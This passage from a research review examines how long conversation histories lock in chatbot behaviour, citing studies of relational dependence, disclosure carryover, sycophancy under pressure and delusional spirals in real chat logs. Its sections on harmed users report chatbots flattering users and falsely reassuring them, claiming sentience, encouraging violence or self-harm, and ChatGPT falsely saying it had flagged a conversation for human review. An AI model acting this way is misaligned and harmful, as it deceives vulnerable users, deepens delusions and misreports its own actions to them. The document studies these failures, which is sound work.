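Conversation length may affect a model's relationship with the user differently from how well it follows instructions. Chen (2026), in *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, measures how far a model casts itself as the user's only support. The scale runs from 0, where the reply directs the user to other people, to 6, where the model presents itself as all the user has. Warmth doesn't affect the score. An affectionate reply can score low if it mentions a sister who would love to hear from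 the user, or high if it tells the user that nobody else understands them.

Chen used system prompts to set up conversations in which the model either encouraged dependence or kept boundaries. Chen then replaced these prompts with a generic one and continued both kinds of conversation with identical neutral messages. To take a measurement without affecting the conversation, Chen copied it, added a fixed neutral message to the copy, scored the reply and discarded the copy.

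The gap between the two kinds of conversation reached about 60 points on a 100-point scale by about the sixth turn and stayed there in histories of up to 36 turns. Shuffling the turns that had set up the relationship didn't remove the gap. Chen then inserted turns that pushed the relationship in another direction. Deleting those turns restored the earlier state, but leaving them in and letting the conversation continue did not.

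This is lock-in in the sense that the effect outlasted the instruction, though the replies written under the old prompt were still in the model's input. The 60-point gap combines two shifts in opposite directions, because Chen compared a dependent history with a boundary-keeping one. The hysteresis from at least one of them, measured against a conversation that never had either prompt, must therefore be less than 60 points.

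The early plateau is also hard to interpret. Chen describes the model as an integrator, which adds up evidence and does not spring back. But a pure integrator would keep adding after the sixth turn. Either the model stops accumulating evidence, or it continues but its replies have already reached the end of the scale. In the second case, a user would find the relationship harder to change after 36 turns than after six, although the readings would be the same. Chen didn't count how many contrary turns it takes to change the relationship at each length, which would settle the question.

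In short conversations, Chen found that the model returned to a single equilibrium, with no lock-in. One passage in the paper describes pushing the model up and then down to test for hysteresis, but the limitations section states that the downward half was never run.

### An independent check with personal disclosures

In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring hysteresis as the opening section defined it. Their simulated users revealed personal matters at four levels, from plain facts (level 1) to emotional vulnerability (level 4). The researchers scored the replies of four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 26 measures, such as whether the model accepts the user's view of a situation or challenges it.

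In one comparison, a user gradually opened up and then returned to level 1, while a matched user stayed at level 1 throughout. When the first user had opened up the most, the replies to the two users differed on 38 of the 104 combinations of model and measure. After the first user had sent four messages back at level 1, 30 of those differences were still detectable, but the median effect had shrunk to 58% of its earlier size. If it kept shrinking at that rate, half would be gone after about five messages and over 90% after twenty. The comparison ended after four, so the effect could also level off above zero.

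One of their examples shows why such persistence isn't necessarily a fault. A user told GPT-5.6 Sol about panic attacks during a project, then spent several messages on schedules and portfolio requirements. When the user mentioned needing to find the marking rubric, the model advised them to stop if searching brought on another panic attack and to ask a trusted adult for help. Some users would find that advice considerate, while others would find it intrusive.

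Kwok and colleagues also provide some evidence that the amount of history matters. When they varied both the depth of the disclosures and the number of turns spent at deeper levels, 85 of 416 comparisons showed a difference. When they raised or lowered the average depth but kept the deepest point and its position fixed, only 10 of 1,248 did. More time spent on painful subjects may therefore strengthen the effect, at least at first. The researchers caution that they can't separate the effects of depth, duration and recency.

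### Do instructions fade while relationships persist?

To explain why relationships outlast assigned characters, Chen proposes a general rule that instructions and personas decay, while states that build up over many turns persist as facts do. On this view, a model treats the relationship as a fact rather than an instruction it must keep following, so a one-sentence instruction to be less clingy would do little against many earlier turns expressing devotion.

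Some evidence suggests that it does. A single assertion placed in the conversation lost about 80% of its effect with each turn. But when Chen built up a user's preferences, facts about the user and a relationship over several turns, these kept 58%, 78% and 46% of their effect, respectively, after the system prompt was removed and neutral conversation followed. Chen also continued an existing dialogue full of dependence under a generic assistant prompt, and the relationship persisted there too, so one can form without an artificial system prompt.

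But the relationship persisted least of the three, at well under the rate for facts, so saying it persists "like facts" overstates the result. The claim that personas decay comes from Luz de Araujo and colleagues, who used different models and measures and much longer conversations. Chen didn't test an assigned character in the same way as the relationship, so differences between the studies could explain part of the contrast.

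Instructions don't always fade, either. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) describes a user who asks a coding assistant to include a function called audit_log in every solution and withdraws the request a few tasks later. Several turns on, the assistant still adds the function, sometimes with a comment that the function has been removed. The model may be copying its earlier solutions, which all contain audit_log. If so, whether a behaviour persists may depend on whether the replies keep displaying it, not on whether it began as an instruction or as a relationship. A model has little chance to display Gaston's character in a shortbread recipe, but it can display devotion in nearly every reply to a lonely user.

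Chen's results also come from one author and from open models with only 7 to 9 billion parameters. A more serious limit is in the measure, because human raters agreed well on extreme replies (0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement) but hardly at all on those in the middle. Giving judge models the whole conversation didn't help. On 84 middling replies, two judges differed by an average of 1.07 points when they saw only the reply and 1.06 when they also saw everything before it.

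Chen therefore makes claims only about the extremes, which is sound. But a real companion relationship that deteriorates over months presumably spends most of that time in the middle of the scale, where this measure could miss a slow slide towards dependence. So the finding that the state doesn't deepen applies only to relationships that a prompt had already pushed to one end. Chen also notes that nobody has yet repeated the test on logs from deployed companion apps.

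### Does it matter which turns came first?

Chen's shuffling test is mild because the turns that set up a relationship all push in the same direction, so changing their order changes little. Kwok and colleagues' version is more demanding because they rearranged disclosures of different depths while keeping the average depth, the deepest point and its position the same. Still, only 5 of 416 comparisons in one set and 1 of 416 in the other showed a difference. A test with 42 simulated people could have missed small effects, but the same methods found many effects of the amount of disclosure.

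The order of information matters more when the model has a task to complete. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, gave two Gemini 2.5 models writing, planning and coding tasks with the same information in different orders. Gemini-2.5-Pro succeeded 42.8% of the time when the ambiguous request came before the clarification, and 50.0% when the clarification came first. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, the figures were 45.7% and 55.4%.

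Lin and colleagues believe that the models commit to one reading of the request and later patch their answer instead of starting over. In their invented example, an assistant polishes a memo for a board meeting, learns that it is for engineers investigating a failure, and adds the technical details but keeps the polished style meant for the board. Success in the ambiguous-first version was lower for coding (24%) than for writing (69%), perhaps because an early guess about a program affects everything built on it. They acknowledge that a general bias towards recent text could explain part of the order effect. They also used Gemini-2.5-Pro to judge the answers, including its own.

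A similar effect appears outside conversation. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), the same piece of evidence shifted four models' estimates more when it came first of ten items than when it came later. The other nine items were neutral and stayed in the same order, so only the position of the evidence changed.

### The claim that drift cannot reverse

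Yao takes the most pessimistic position, that drift can slow but never reverse while the conversation continues. A correction doesn't delete the faulty reply, which can still affect later ones. Users also miss some faults, so uncorrected guesses pile up. In Yao's account, the model eventually enters a "critical regime", where it treats the correction as evidence for its old guess, as in the story of the tired user and the report. Yao concludes that only ending the interaction or clearing the history can stop drift.

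The premise is right, and *Lost with a Map* shows that replaced values can keep influencing a model. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because old text can remain in the history while its influence shrinks or newer text outweighs it. Kwok and colleagues measured such a decline. In Lu and colleagues' information-broker conversation, Qwen also returned to the assistant persona, although nothing had been deleted from the history. Yao could reply that this is a different kind of drift, since the framework is about guesses about the user. But the framework offers no way to measure those guesses, so it is hard to say what would count as a reversal.

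The framework rests on the illustrative story about the report, on Yao's observations of long-term use, and on a simulation by other researchers in which a perfectly rational user talks to a sycophantic chatbot and still comes to believe something false. The simulation concerns the user's beliefs and doesn't test whether a model's drift can reverse. Yao calls the framework qualitative and lists irreversibility among the predictions that still need testing.

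The best experimental evidence that damage builds up with length comes from bookkeeping tasks. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, ran conversations of 100 exchanges in which, for example, the user reports a delivery of 40 crates to a warehouse and then asks how many it holds. Although the questions stayed equally difficult, accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty exchanges and stayed low. Replacing the history with a correct summary of the current state raised accuracy by 52 to 59 percentage points.

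This collapse was hard to see in the replies, because their logical coherence fell far less than their accuracy and repeated answers to the same question became more alike in wording. The summary removed old mistakes, shortened the input and supplied the right figures together, so the experiment can't show which of these helped. The three models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, are also old and fairly weak.

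Length alone may not make models less accurate. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) lengthened conversations by repeating a turn without changing what the user wanted, and accuracy stayed about the same. Accuracy fell when the extra turns contained further changes of mind. A long conversation in which the user wants the same thing throughout may therefore be easier for a model than a short one with many revisions.

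### When models talk to each other

In physics, an attractor is a state that a system settles into from many different starting points, as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Ko and Geiping looked for similar attractors in 20-turn debates between models on 20 topics, such as zoos and the death penalty. They turned each reply into an embedding and removed the part due to the topic. When a model debated a copy of itself, the embeddings tended to end up in a region typical of that model. The same thing happened when the models weren't assigned sides, and when the researchers repeated selected debates.

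These regions are broad. The spread across topics shrank between the first and last turns for three of eight models and grew for the other five. The main separation score also makes the regions look more distinct than they are. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's own final replies. Ko and Geiping treat any score above 1 as a sign of separation, but the average distance already includes both models' spread, so the score can't fall below 1 even if the regions coincide. A standard clustering measure, which runs from −1 to 1, gave 0.066 for grouping by model, which is weak but better than the −0.032 for grouping by topic.

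When two different models debated, they usually moved towards each other, and their final replies were 24% closer on average than when each debated itself. Claude Haiku moved least and GPT-4.1 nano most. Agreement also rose from 0.28 in the early turns to 0.69 in the late ones, on a scale from −1 to 1, and direct rebuttals became rarer.

Ko and Geiping cite a more extreme case from Anthropic, in which copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from discussing philosophy to thanking each other and finally to exchanging symbols in over 90% of their conversations. One suggested explanation is that each copy responds with a slightly stronger version of the other's enthusiasm.

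A person could take part in a loop like that, especially if they welcome the model's growing warmth. But people also get bored, change the subject, or leave and come back in a different mood. Where a debate ended depended heavily on which models took part, so a human partner would presumably change the outcome too. The study included no people, so it doesn't show where conversations with them end up. A true attractor would also count against a lasting influence of the opening turns, because conversations would end up in the same place despite starting differently.

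### Which of the four claims survive?

The evidence clearly supports the claim that history affects replies, but it supports only a limited form of lock-in. A relationship can persist after the prompt that created it is gone, and a personal disclosure can still have effects after the subject changes. However, the first result comes from small models, and the second effect was already shrinking after four messages.

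Little evidence suggests that the hold of earlier turns keeps growing with length. The gap in Chen's study stopped widening by about the sixth turn, and the steep losses in Şenol's bookkeeping tasks came within the first twenty exchanges. But none of these studies compared how many contrary turns it takes to redirect a model after 5, 20 and 80 turns of the same behaviour, so users who say that long conversations are harder to redirect could still be right.

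Path dependence in the strict sense, where the order of earlier turns matters, has the least support for relationships, because changing the order made little difference. These conversations instead look "phat-dependent", Page's term for outcomes that depend on which events occurred but not on their order. The strict claim holds up better for tasks, where an early misunderstanding can shape a draft or a program before the user has a chance to correct it.

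## What do the chat logs of people who were harmed show?

The chat logs of people who became delusional while using chatbots are consistent with a feedback loop, in which false claims from either side make the other side more likely to make false claims. The chatbots' own earlier claims had the largest cumulative effect. Most of the experiments described so far used fixed messages or simulated users, whereas these logs come from people whose beliefs could change as the conversation went on. But the logs are weaker evidence about causes than the experiments are, because nobody can rerun the conversations with a more careful chatbot to see whether the person would have stayed well.

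### Nineteen people and 390,000 messages

A team led from Stanford University collected chat logs from 19 people and published two analyses of them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes what the users and chatbots wrote. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each side influenced the other. The message count is 391,562 in the first paper and 390,447 in the second.

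Many of the logs came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots harmed them. Others came through a survey or from journalists. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, so we can't use the data to estimate how common delusions are among chatbot users, or to work out which features separate these conversations from harmless ones. One person supplied 121,415 messages, almost a third of the total, and another supplied 125. Where the researchers could identify the chatbot, it was mostly GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

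About half of the users came to believe in a pseudoscientific theory, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and about half discussed AI as sentient. Some of the delusions began with fiction. One person who was writing a screenplay with the chatbot became attached to a recurring character, had the chatbot play that character and developed romantic feelings for it. Another, who was discussing science fiction, came to think they were a character with supernatural powers.

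Moore and colleagues wrote 28 codes for user and chatbot behaviours, and had Gemini 3 Flash apply them to every message, with the three previous messages as context. By this count, the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. They often restated an idea, enlarged it and told the user how special it was. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience.

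The percentages are probably too high. In 280 randomly chosen messages, ten for each code, Gemini found 49 matches. A majority of human raters agreed with only 19 of those and found 6 that Gemini had missed, for a total of 25. The raters agreed only moderately with each other (0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

In these chat logs, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages. It was more than 50% longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient.

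The result mostly shows that romance and claims of sentience are more common in long conversations. The calculation adjusted for how far through the conversation each message came, as a share of the total, so a message at the halfway point with 200 messages still to come must belong to a conversation of about 400. Romance and claims of sentience may prolong conversations, or long conversations may allow more time for intimacy to develop.

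Two of the researchers read every message that Gemini had flagged as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of the suicidal cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. They discouraged violence in only 16.7% of the violent cases. They encouraged it in 17% according to the paper's text, but in 33.3% according to a chart.

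One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would kill people there. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back and then, if he still wanted to, take revenge with her beside him. One of the 19 people died by suicide while messaging with a chatbot. Reading the flagged messages removed false alarms but couldn't reveal cries for help that Gemini had missed, for instance because the user wrote in euphemisms.

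### Four paths of influence

Mehta and colleagues used a language model to label whether each message endorsed a delusion. They defined endorsement as apparent belief in something impossible or highly implausible, and excluded jokes, metaphors and fiction. The model labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' as endorsements.

They then assumed that each endorsement could raise the chance of another along four paths: from the chatbot to the user, from the user to the chatbot, from the user to their own later messages, and from the chatbot to its own later replies. Each path has a store of influence, z, which changes every time the recipient writes:

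z_t = e^(−λ) (z_(t−1) + u_t)

Here u_t is the number of new delusional messages on that path since the recipient last wrote. A share e^(−λ) of the accumulated influence remains after each step, so the influence fades faster when the decay rate λ is higher. The half-life, ln(2)/λ, is the number of the recipient's own messages before half of the influence is gone.

Two stores feed into each new message. For the chatbot's next reply,

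log-odds of endorsing a delusion = α_C + β_CC z_CC + β_HC z_HC

where C is the chatbot and H the human. The first letter of each pair is the source and the second the recipient, so HC is the user's influence on the chatbot. The number α_C sets how likely the chatbot is to endorse a delusion when both stores are empty, and each β is the strength of a path. The formula for the user's next message has the same form, with α_H, HH and CH.

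The strengths, half-lives and averages in the table are the published estimates, and the three columns between them are calculated from the formula. The last four columns show how much each path adds to the log-odds.

| Path | Strength β | Half-life | After one delusional message | After five in a row | Limit | Average in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.5 | 0.95 | 2.99 | 4.03 | 1.09 |
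| User on themselves | 1.01 | 2.4 | 0.76 | 2.30 | 3.00 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 0.24 |

The strength of 5.68 for the user's influence on the chatbot is larger than the effect on the next reply, because the formula applies one step of decay before a message has any effect. A delusional message from the user therefore adds 1.25 to the log-odds that the chatbot's next reply is delusional, which multiplies the odds by about 3.5. This is the largest immediate effect of the four, but less than a quarter of it remains for the reply after that.

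The chatbot's influence on itself starts smaller and lasts longer. One delusional reply adds 0.95 to the log-odds that the next reply is delusional, and 0.73 to the log-odds for the reply after that. Two delusional replies in a row therefore add 1.68 to the log-odds for the third. As in the earlier toy example with forgetting, the total levels off if the run continues, here at 4.03.

The effect of a single delusional message thus fades within a few exchanges, but the episode can continue for as long as new ones arrive before the effect of the old ones has faded. When no earlier delusional messages still have an effect, the average chatbot has a 7% chance of endorsing a delusion in its next reply, and the average user has a 5% chance. After a long unbroken run of delusional messages on both sides, the chances are 96% for the chatbot and 72% for the user. If the user then writes one sober message,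 the chatbot's next reply still has an 86% chance of endorsing the delusion, mostly because of what the chatbot itself has already written.

Real conversations move in and out of delusion, so the stores of accumulated influence are usually well below their limits. Even so, the chatbot's influence on itself multiplied the odds of a delusional reply by at least 7.4 in about a quarter of chatbot messages. The user's influence on themselves was that strong in only 2.8% of user messages. High levels of accumulated influence also lasted much longer than the effect of any single message. After 17 replies, the chatbot's accumulated influence on itself was still detectably correlated with its earlier level.

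Mehta and colleagues conclude that users tend to cause sharp, brief rises in delusion, which the chatbot then sustains. Chatbots' and users' influences on their own later messages have similar strengths and half-lives. The average influence is nonetheless higher for chatbots (1.09 against 0.39), mainly because they endorsed delusions almost twice as often as users did, so more influence from earlier messages had built up.

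The calculation is also relevant to whether long conversations are harder to redirect. By the formula, the chatbot's influence on itself reaches 93% of its limit after ten delusional replies in a row, so a hundred would make it only slightly stronger. But this levelling off follows from the formula's assumption that earlier replies lose influence as the conversation continues, and these logs don't provide independent evidence for it.

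### Why the estimates fall short of cause and effect

To test whether the influence runs both ways, Mehta and colleagues refitted the formula without the path from chatbot to user. The fit became significantly worse (χ² = 2,988 with three degrees of freedom). This means the chatbot's earlier messages help predict what the user will say next, even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages. Economists call this Granger causality. It is necessary for influence but doesn't prove it, and with this many messages even a small effect would be statistically significant.

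A shared topic could produce much of this pattern, as it probably did for refusals in the carryover data. The formula gives each person, but not each conversation, a separate starting level. It would therefore count a cluster of delusional messages in a chat about sentient AI as influence even if no message affected the next. Controlled tests with planted errors make it plausible that a chatbot's false claims lead to more false claims, but they can't measure how much of the estimate reflects real influence.

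The labels are another weak point. Most human raters disagreed with the labelling model on about a quarter of the chatbot messages it called delusional, and on about a third of the user messages. The labelling model also read the three previous messages for context. If delusional context made it more likely to label the next message delusional, that alone would make messages appear to have a short-lived influence on the ones that follow.

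Finally, the half-lives describe what people wrote, which may change much faster than what they believed. A user who turns from a cosmic theory to a question about dinner may still believe the theory. The formula also empties all four stores at the start of each new conversation, although the person remembers the last one. One user got the chatbot to write a ritual message that preserved its personality, then pasted the message into one new conversation after another. A half-life of 0.8 messages therefore probably understates how long a chatbot's claims affect a person.

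### Allan Brooks's million-word conversation

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter who lived near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi after watching a video with his son. Over the next three weeks he spent 300 hours talking with it and came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the world's payments and communications. The *New York Times* analysed the transcript, in which Brooks wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT more than a million. The article also appeared in DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*.

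On the first day, Brooks remarked that current methods for modelling the world seemed too flat, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, sees that as the point where ChatGPT's tone shifted from straightforward to flattering. Eight hours after the question about pi, Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT said no. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times in all, and ChatGPT reassured him each time. When security experts didn't answer his warnings, ChatGPT told him that his findings were too serious for them to reply.

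Brooks's doubts show how a chatbot's consistency with its earlier messages can matter in practice. He repeatedly gave ChatGPT chances to withdraw its claims, but by then the conversation contained hundreds of messages that treated the discovery as real. Eventually he described the theory to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true close to zero. He went back to ChatGPT, and after a long argument it said that the discovery was false.

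The newspaper also ran what amounts to a small prefill test, giving Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts of fewer than 20 messages and having each model write the next reply. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, wherever in the conversation the excerpt began. For example, when Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and hadn't eaten that day, all three confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat.

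So Gemini rejected the theory when Brooks presented it from scratch but went along with it when earlier turns had treated it as true. This suggests that even a short history was enough to make the difference. The comparison is imperfect because Brooks asked Gemini for a verdict, while the message about not eating contained no such request, and he may have used a different version of Gemini.

Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, studied the full transcript with Brooks's permission. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) recounts that ChatGPT kept making false claims even after Brooks had stopped believing the delusion. When Brooks wanted to report what had happened, ChatGPT told him it had escalated the conversation to OpenAI and flagged it for human review, which it had no ability to do. When Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team himself, the first personal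 reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him.

Adler also ran ChatGPT's messages through classifiers that OpenAI had developed and published as part of research with MIT. According to Futurism, more than 85% of the messages showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed that Brooks was unique. To interpret these figures, we would need the same figures for ordinary conversations from that period, because ChatGPT may still have been very agreeable with everyone. OpenAI had withdrawn an exceptionally flattering update only the month before. OpenAI told *Fortune* that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*).

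Brooks told Michigan Public (2026) that he had suicidal thoughts and felt deeply ashamed after he realised the truth. He now belongs to a support group for people with similar experiences. Moore and colleagues thank him for helping them find participants, so his story and their data are not entirely independent evidence.

### Habits that users bring to each new chat

Ordinary users also settle into patterns, though far less dramatic ones. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied the first messages of about 140,000 chats by 7,955 people, from April 2023 to May 2024. They separated what each person asked for from the phrasing they used, such as "can you" or "I need".

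People kept bringing new tasks at a steady rate, but within about five chats they settled on two to four ways of asking. This narrowing disappeared when the researchers shuffled the order of each person's chats, so it reflects a real change over time. Different people settled on different phrasings, and there was no sign that they were converging on the most effective one.

People's early wording also strongly predicted their later wording. Those who wrote "please" in their first five chats used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Across 13 such words and phrases, people who used one early were 5.7 to 49 times as likely as others to use it later. For an arbitrary letter, b, the ratio was only 2.2.

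People who say "please" in their early chats may keep saying it because they are polite, rather than because they formed a habit. Zhu and colleagues tried to rule this out with a regression that gives each person their own baseline tendency to use a word, and early use still had a large effect. But whether someone said "please" in their first five chats is fixed for that person, so the regression still compares polite people with less polite ones and can't separate the effect of an early habit from personality. The researchers say that such logs can't support causal claims.

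Better evidence that the habits can partly change comes from 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Their phrasing had become very uniform, but after the switch it varied about as much as a new user's. Some may have brought different tasks to the new model, which would also change their wording.

This research concerns how people phrase requests, and it would be a stretch to apply its findings to delusions. It does show why deleting a conversation may not give a fresh start, because the user comes back with the same habits. That may matter most for personal conversations, since emotional support had the most distinctive phrasing of the six kinds of task in the study.

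### Would the delusions have developed anyway?

Some psychiatrists think that many of these people were already becoming ill and that the chatbot only gave their delusions a subject. People had delusions about radio and television long before chatbots, and few would say that television caused them. Researchers told Columbia Magazine that they had no reason to think chatbot use alone could cause psychosis. They suspect that the people who reportedly had breakdowns were already close to serious mental illness, and that a chatbot's personal feedback can affect such people especially strongly.

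The logs can't refute this view, because they come only from people who became delusional. Even a complete transcript may not be enough to establish what was wrong with the person. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of Brooks's conversation saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, and thought Brooks's cannabis use was significant. Brooks's therapist didn't think he was psychotic or clinically delusional.

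*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a case that is harder to reconcile with the rival view. A man in his twenties began using ChatGPT heavily for his master's thesis and gradually started discussing personal matters with it. Within eight weeks he had severe mania and believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs. He had no personal or family history of mental illness, used no drugs, and was well and working full-time seven months after leaving hospital.

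Still, mania often first appears at about that age, and it can keep someone up all night talking to a chatbot as easily as all-night conversations can bring on mania. In a larger study at one medical centre, 61% of cases of "AI psychosis" were first episodes (Dolan, 2026, *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*). We would expect this if chatbots set off new illnesses, but also if people in the early, undiagnosed stages of an illness talk to chatbots a great deal.

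Chatbots differ in how they respond to users with the same symptoms. Researchers at City University of New York and King's College London simulated a user with symptoms of psychosis. Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model were more careful, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*. Because the user was simulated, the test can't show whether the careful replies would have kept a real person well.

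The two views are also more compatible than they seem. Mehta and colleagues point out that delusional ideas are fairly common in the general population. Whether they amount to an illness depends mostly on how much they occupy a person, how firmly the person believes them and how much distress they cause. A chatbot that keeps returning to an idea and agreeing with it could increase all three, even if it didn't introduce the idea. Brooks might have had his odd thought about mathematics anyway, but without ChatGPT he would probably not have spent 300 hours on it.

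## Once a conversation has gone wrong, what brings it back?

Removing the faulty turns from the conversation history works much more reliably than telling the model to ignore them, though the best evidence for this comes from small models answering quiz questions. Removing turns also throws away anything useful in them. A model that has gradually stopped playing its character needs a reminder instead, and the effect wears off quickly. Some larger models can recover from an older model's bad replies with the full history in place, but published success rates range from 10% to 91%, depending on the model and the test.

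### After the user takes back a false claim

*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) measured how much of a user's influence remains after the user insists on a wrong answer and then withdraws it. Seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters each answered 500 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and 500 from MMLU-Pro, which has harder questions from many academic fields.

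For every question, Shnaidman picked a wrong answer at random before testing any model. The user first suggests this answer might be correct, then claims to be pretty sure of it, and finally insists it is definitely correct. The model answers after each message. The user then asks the model to forget the earlier preference and answer from factual knowledge only.

The hysteresis gap is the part of the effect that remains:

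Δ = p_repair(w) − p_clean(w)

Here w is the wrong answer that the user pushed, and p_repair(w) is its probability after the attempted repair. The baseline, p_clean(w), is the probability of w when the model gets the question with no earlier conversation.

One MMLU-Pro question concerns a power line strung between two towers. With no earlier conversation, Gemma-2-2B correctly chose 320 newtons. After the user pushed for 400 newtons and then withdrew the claim, the model chose 400. If its probabilities for this question matched its averages for the whole set, the probability of the wrong answer would start at 0.10, rise to 0.89 under pressure and fall only to 0.83 after the withdrawal. The hysteresis gap would be 0.83 − 0.10 = 0.73, so the withdrawal would undo less than 8% of the increase.

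Most models recovered better than that. Averaged over the 14 pairs, the probability of the wrong answer rose from 0.10 to 0.85 under pressure, then fell to 0.40 after the request to ignore it, which removed about 60% of the effect. Larger models did well on common misconceptions, with gaps of 0.01 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.04 for Qwen2.5-14B. On the harder questions, both still had gaps above 0.26, perhaps because they were less sure of the right answer initially.

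The length of the conversation doesn't explain the gap, because a neutral conversation of the same length left none (−0.007). The models also weren't just repeating a letter. When Shnaidman moved the wrong answer to a different letter, the smallest model still chose that answer 55 to 60% of the time, and it chose the old letter about as often as chance would predict.

Mentioning the wrong answer once, without arguing for it, left a gap of 0.165. Even a message that called the answer unsupported or incorrect left a gap of 0.072. Insisting on it left a larger gap, 0.303 on average. But the insistent user repeats the answer three times, and the model usually ends up giving it too, so repetition may explain some of the difference. Shnaidman acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of the user's pressure from the model's tendency to stay consistent with its own earlier answers.

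### Which repairs work?

Shnaidman compared the request to ignore the pressure with several other repairs.

| Repair | Earlier conversation that the model still reads | Pairs restored, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks the model to ignore the earlier preference | All of it | 2 |
| The user admits that the claim was wrong | All of it | 2 |
| The system prompt warns about unsupported claims | All of it | 2 |
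| The user asks the model to check the facts before answering | All of it | 3 |
| A neutral summary replaces the history | A two-message summary | 11 |
| A rebuilt statement of the facts replaces the history | A note that excludes the user's claims | 12 |
| The software deletes the history | None | 14 |

The table understates how well the first four repairs work, because the standard is strict. A pair counts as restored only if five averages are close to their values without pressure. For example, accuracy can be at most one percentage point lower. For Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, asking the model to ignore the pressure removed almost 99% of the pressure's effect on the wrong answer's probability, but the pair still failed because accuracy remained 3.4 points lower.

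Deleting the history also guarantees a perfect score, because the model then receives exactly the same prompt as in the baseline and its answers have to match. Shnaidman treats deletion as an upper bound for comparison and doesn't recommend it as a practical repair.

The summary and the rebuilt statement come closer to something a real product could use. But neither kept anything useful from the conversation, since the final message repeated the question and its options anyway. The summary stated only that some options had come up and that no user claim counted as verified. The results therefore show that a short replacement can be harmless, but not that a summary could keep the good parts of a long conversation while leaving out the bad ones.

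Removing only the most forceful message did little. In five pairs with large gaps, this reduced the average gap from 0.462 to 0.408. With only the first, mild suggestion left, the gap was still 0.278, or 60% of the original, and it disappeared only when all three messages were removed. This fits the earlier finding that a conversation's effect builds mostly in the first few exchanges. An editor who removes only the most forceful turn may therefore leave most of the problem in place.

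Shnaidman also tried keeping the whole history and adding a block of trusted evidence. Accuracy rose from 37% with the simple request to 93%, and the rate at which models chose the user's wrong answer fell from 41% to 4%. But the evidence came from the question sets' reference answers. The models got only about half of the questions right even without pressure, so the evidence must have supplied many answers they didn't know as well as counteracting the user. A chatbot could perhaps look up a reliable source when the dispute is about a fact, but there are no reference answers for a companion relationship or a tragic romance.

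Another reason to be cautious about applying these results to role-play is that the effects were weaker and varied more between models in Shnaidman's exploratory tests with open-ended answers. Deletion did work in Chen's experiments on relationships too, but those models were also small.

### Finding the turn that went wrong

The history in Shnaidman's test contained nothing worth keeping, so deleting it did no harm. But someone who has spent 80 turns on a story, or on explaining their situation, would lose a great deal. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) presents a method called Loci that tries to remove only the misunderstanding. It treats a conversation as a series of constraints on what the user wants. When the user rejects a suggestion, at least one of the recorded constraints is probably wrong, and Loci estimates which.

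Suppose a user wants a direct flight that leaves no earlier than 6 p.m., but the assistant records "before 6 p.m." It offers a direct afternoon flight, and the user turns it down. Four other flights are available. Two are direct and leave in the evening, so they break only the recorded time constraint. One leaves in the afternoon with a stop, so it breaks only the direct-flight constraint. The last leaves in the evening with a stop and breaks both.

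If the assistant records constraints correctly 90% of the time, a simple version of the method gives each flight a factor of 0.9 for every constraint it meets and 0.1 for every one it breaks. Multiplying the factors gives the first three flights a weight of 0.09 each and the last a weight of 0.01. Dividing by the total, 0.28, turns the weights into probabilities. The score of constraint i is then

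c_i = Σ_x b(x) [1 − ℓ_i(x)]

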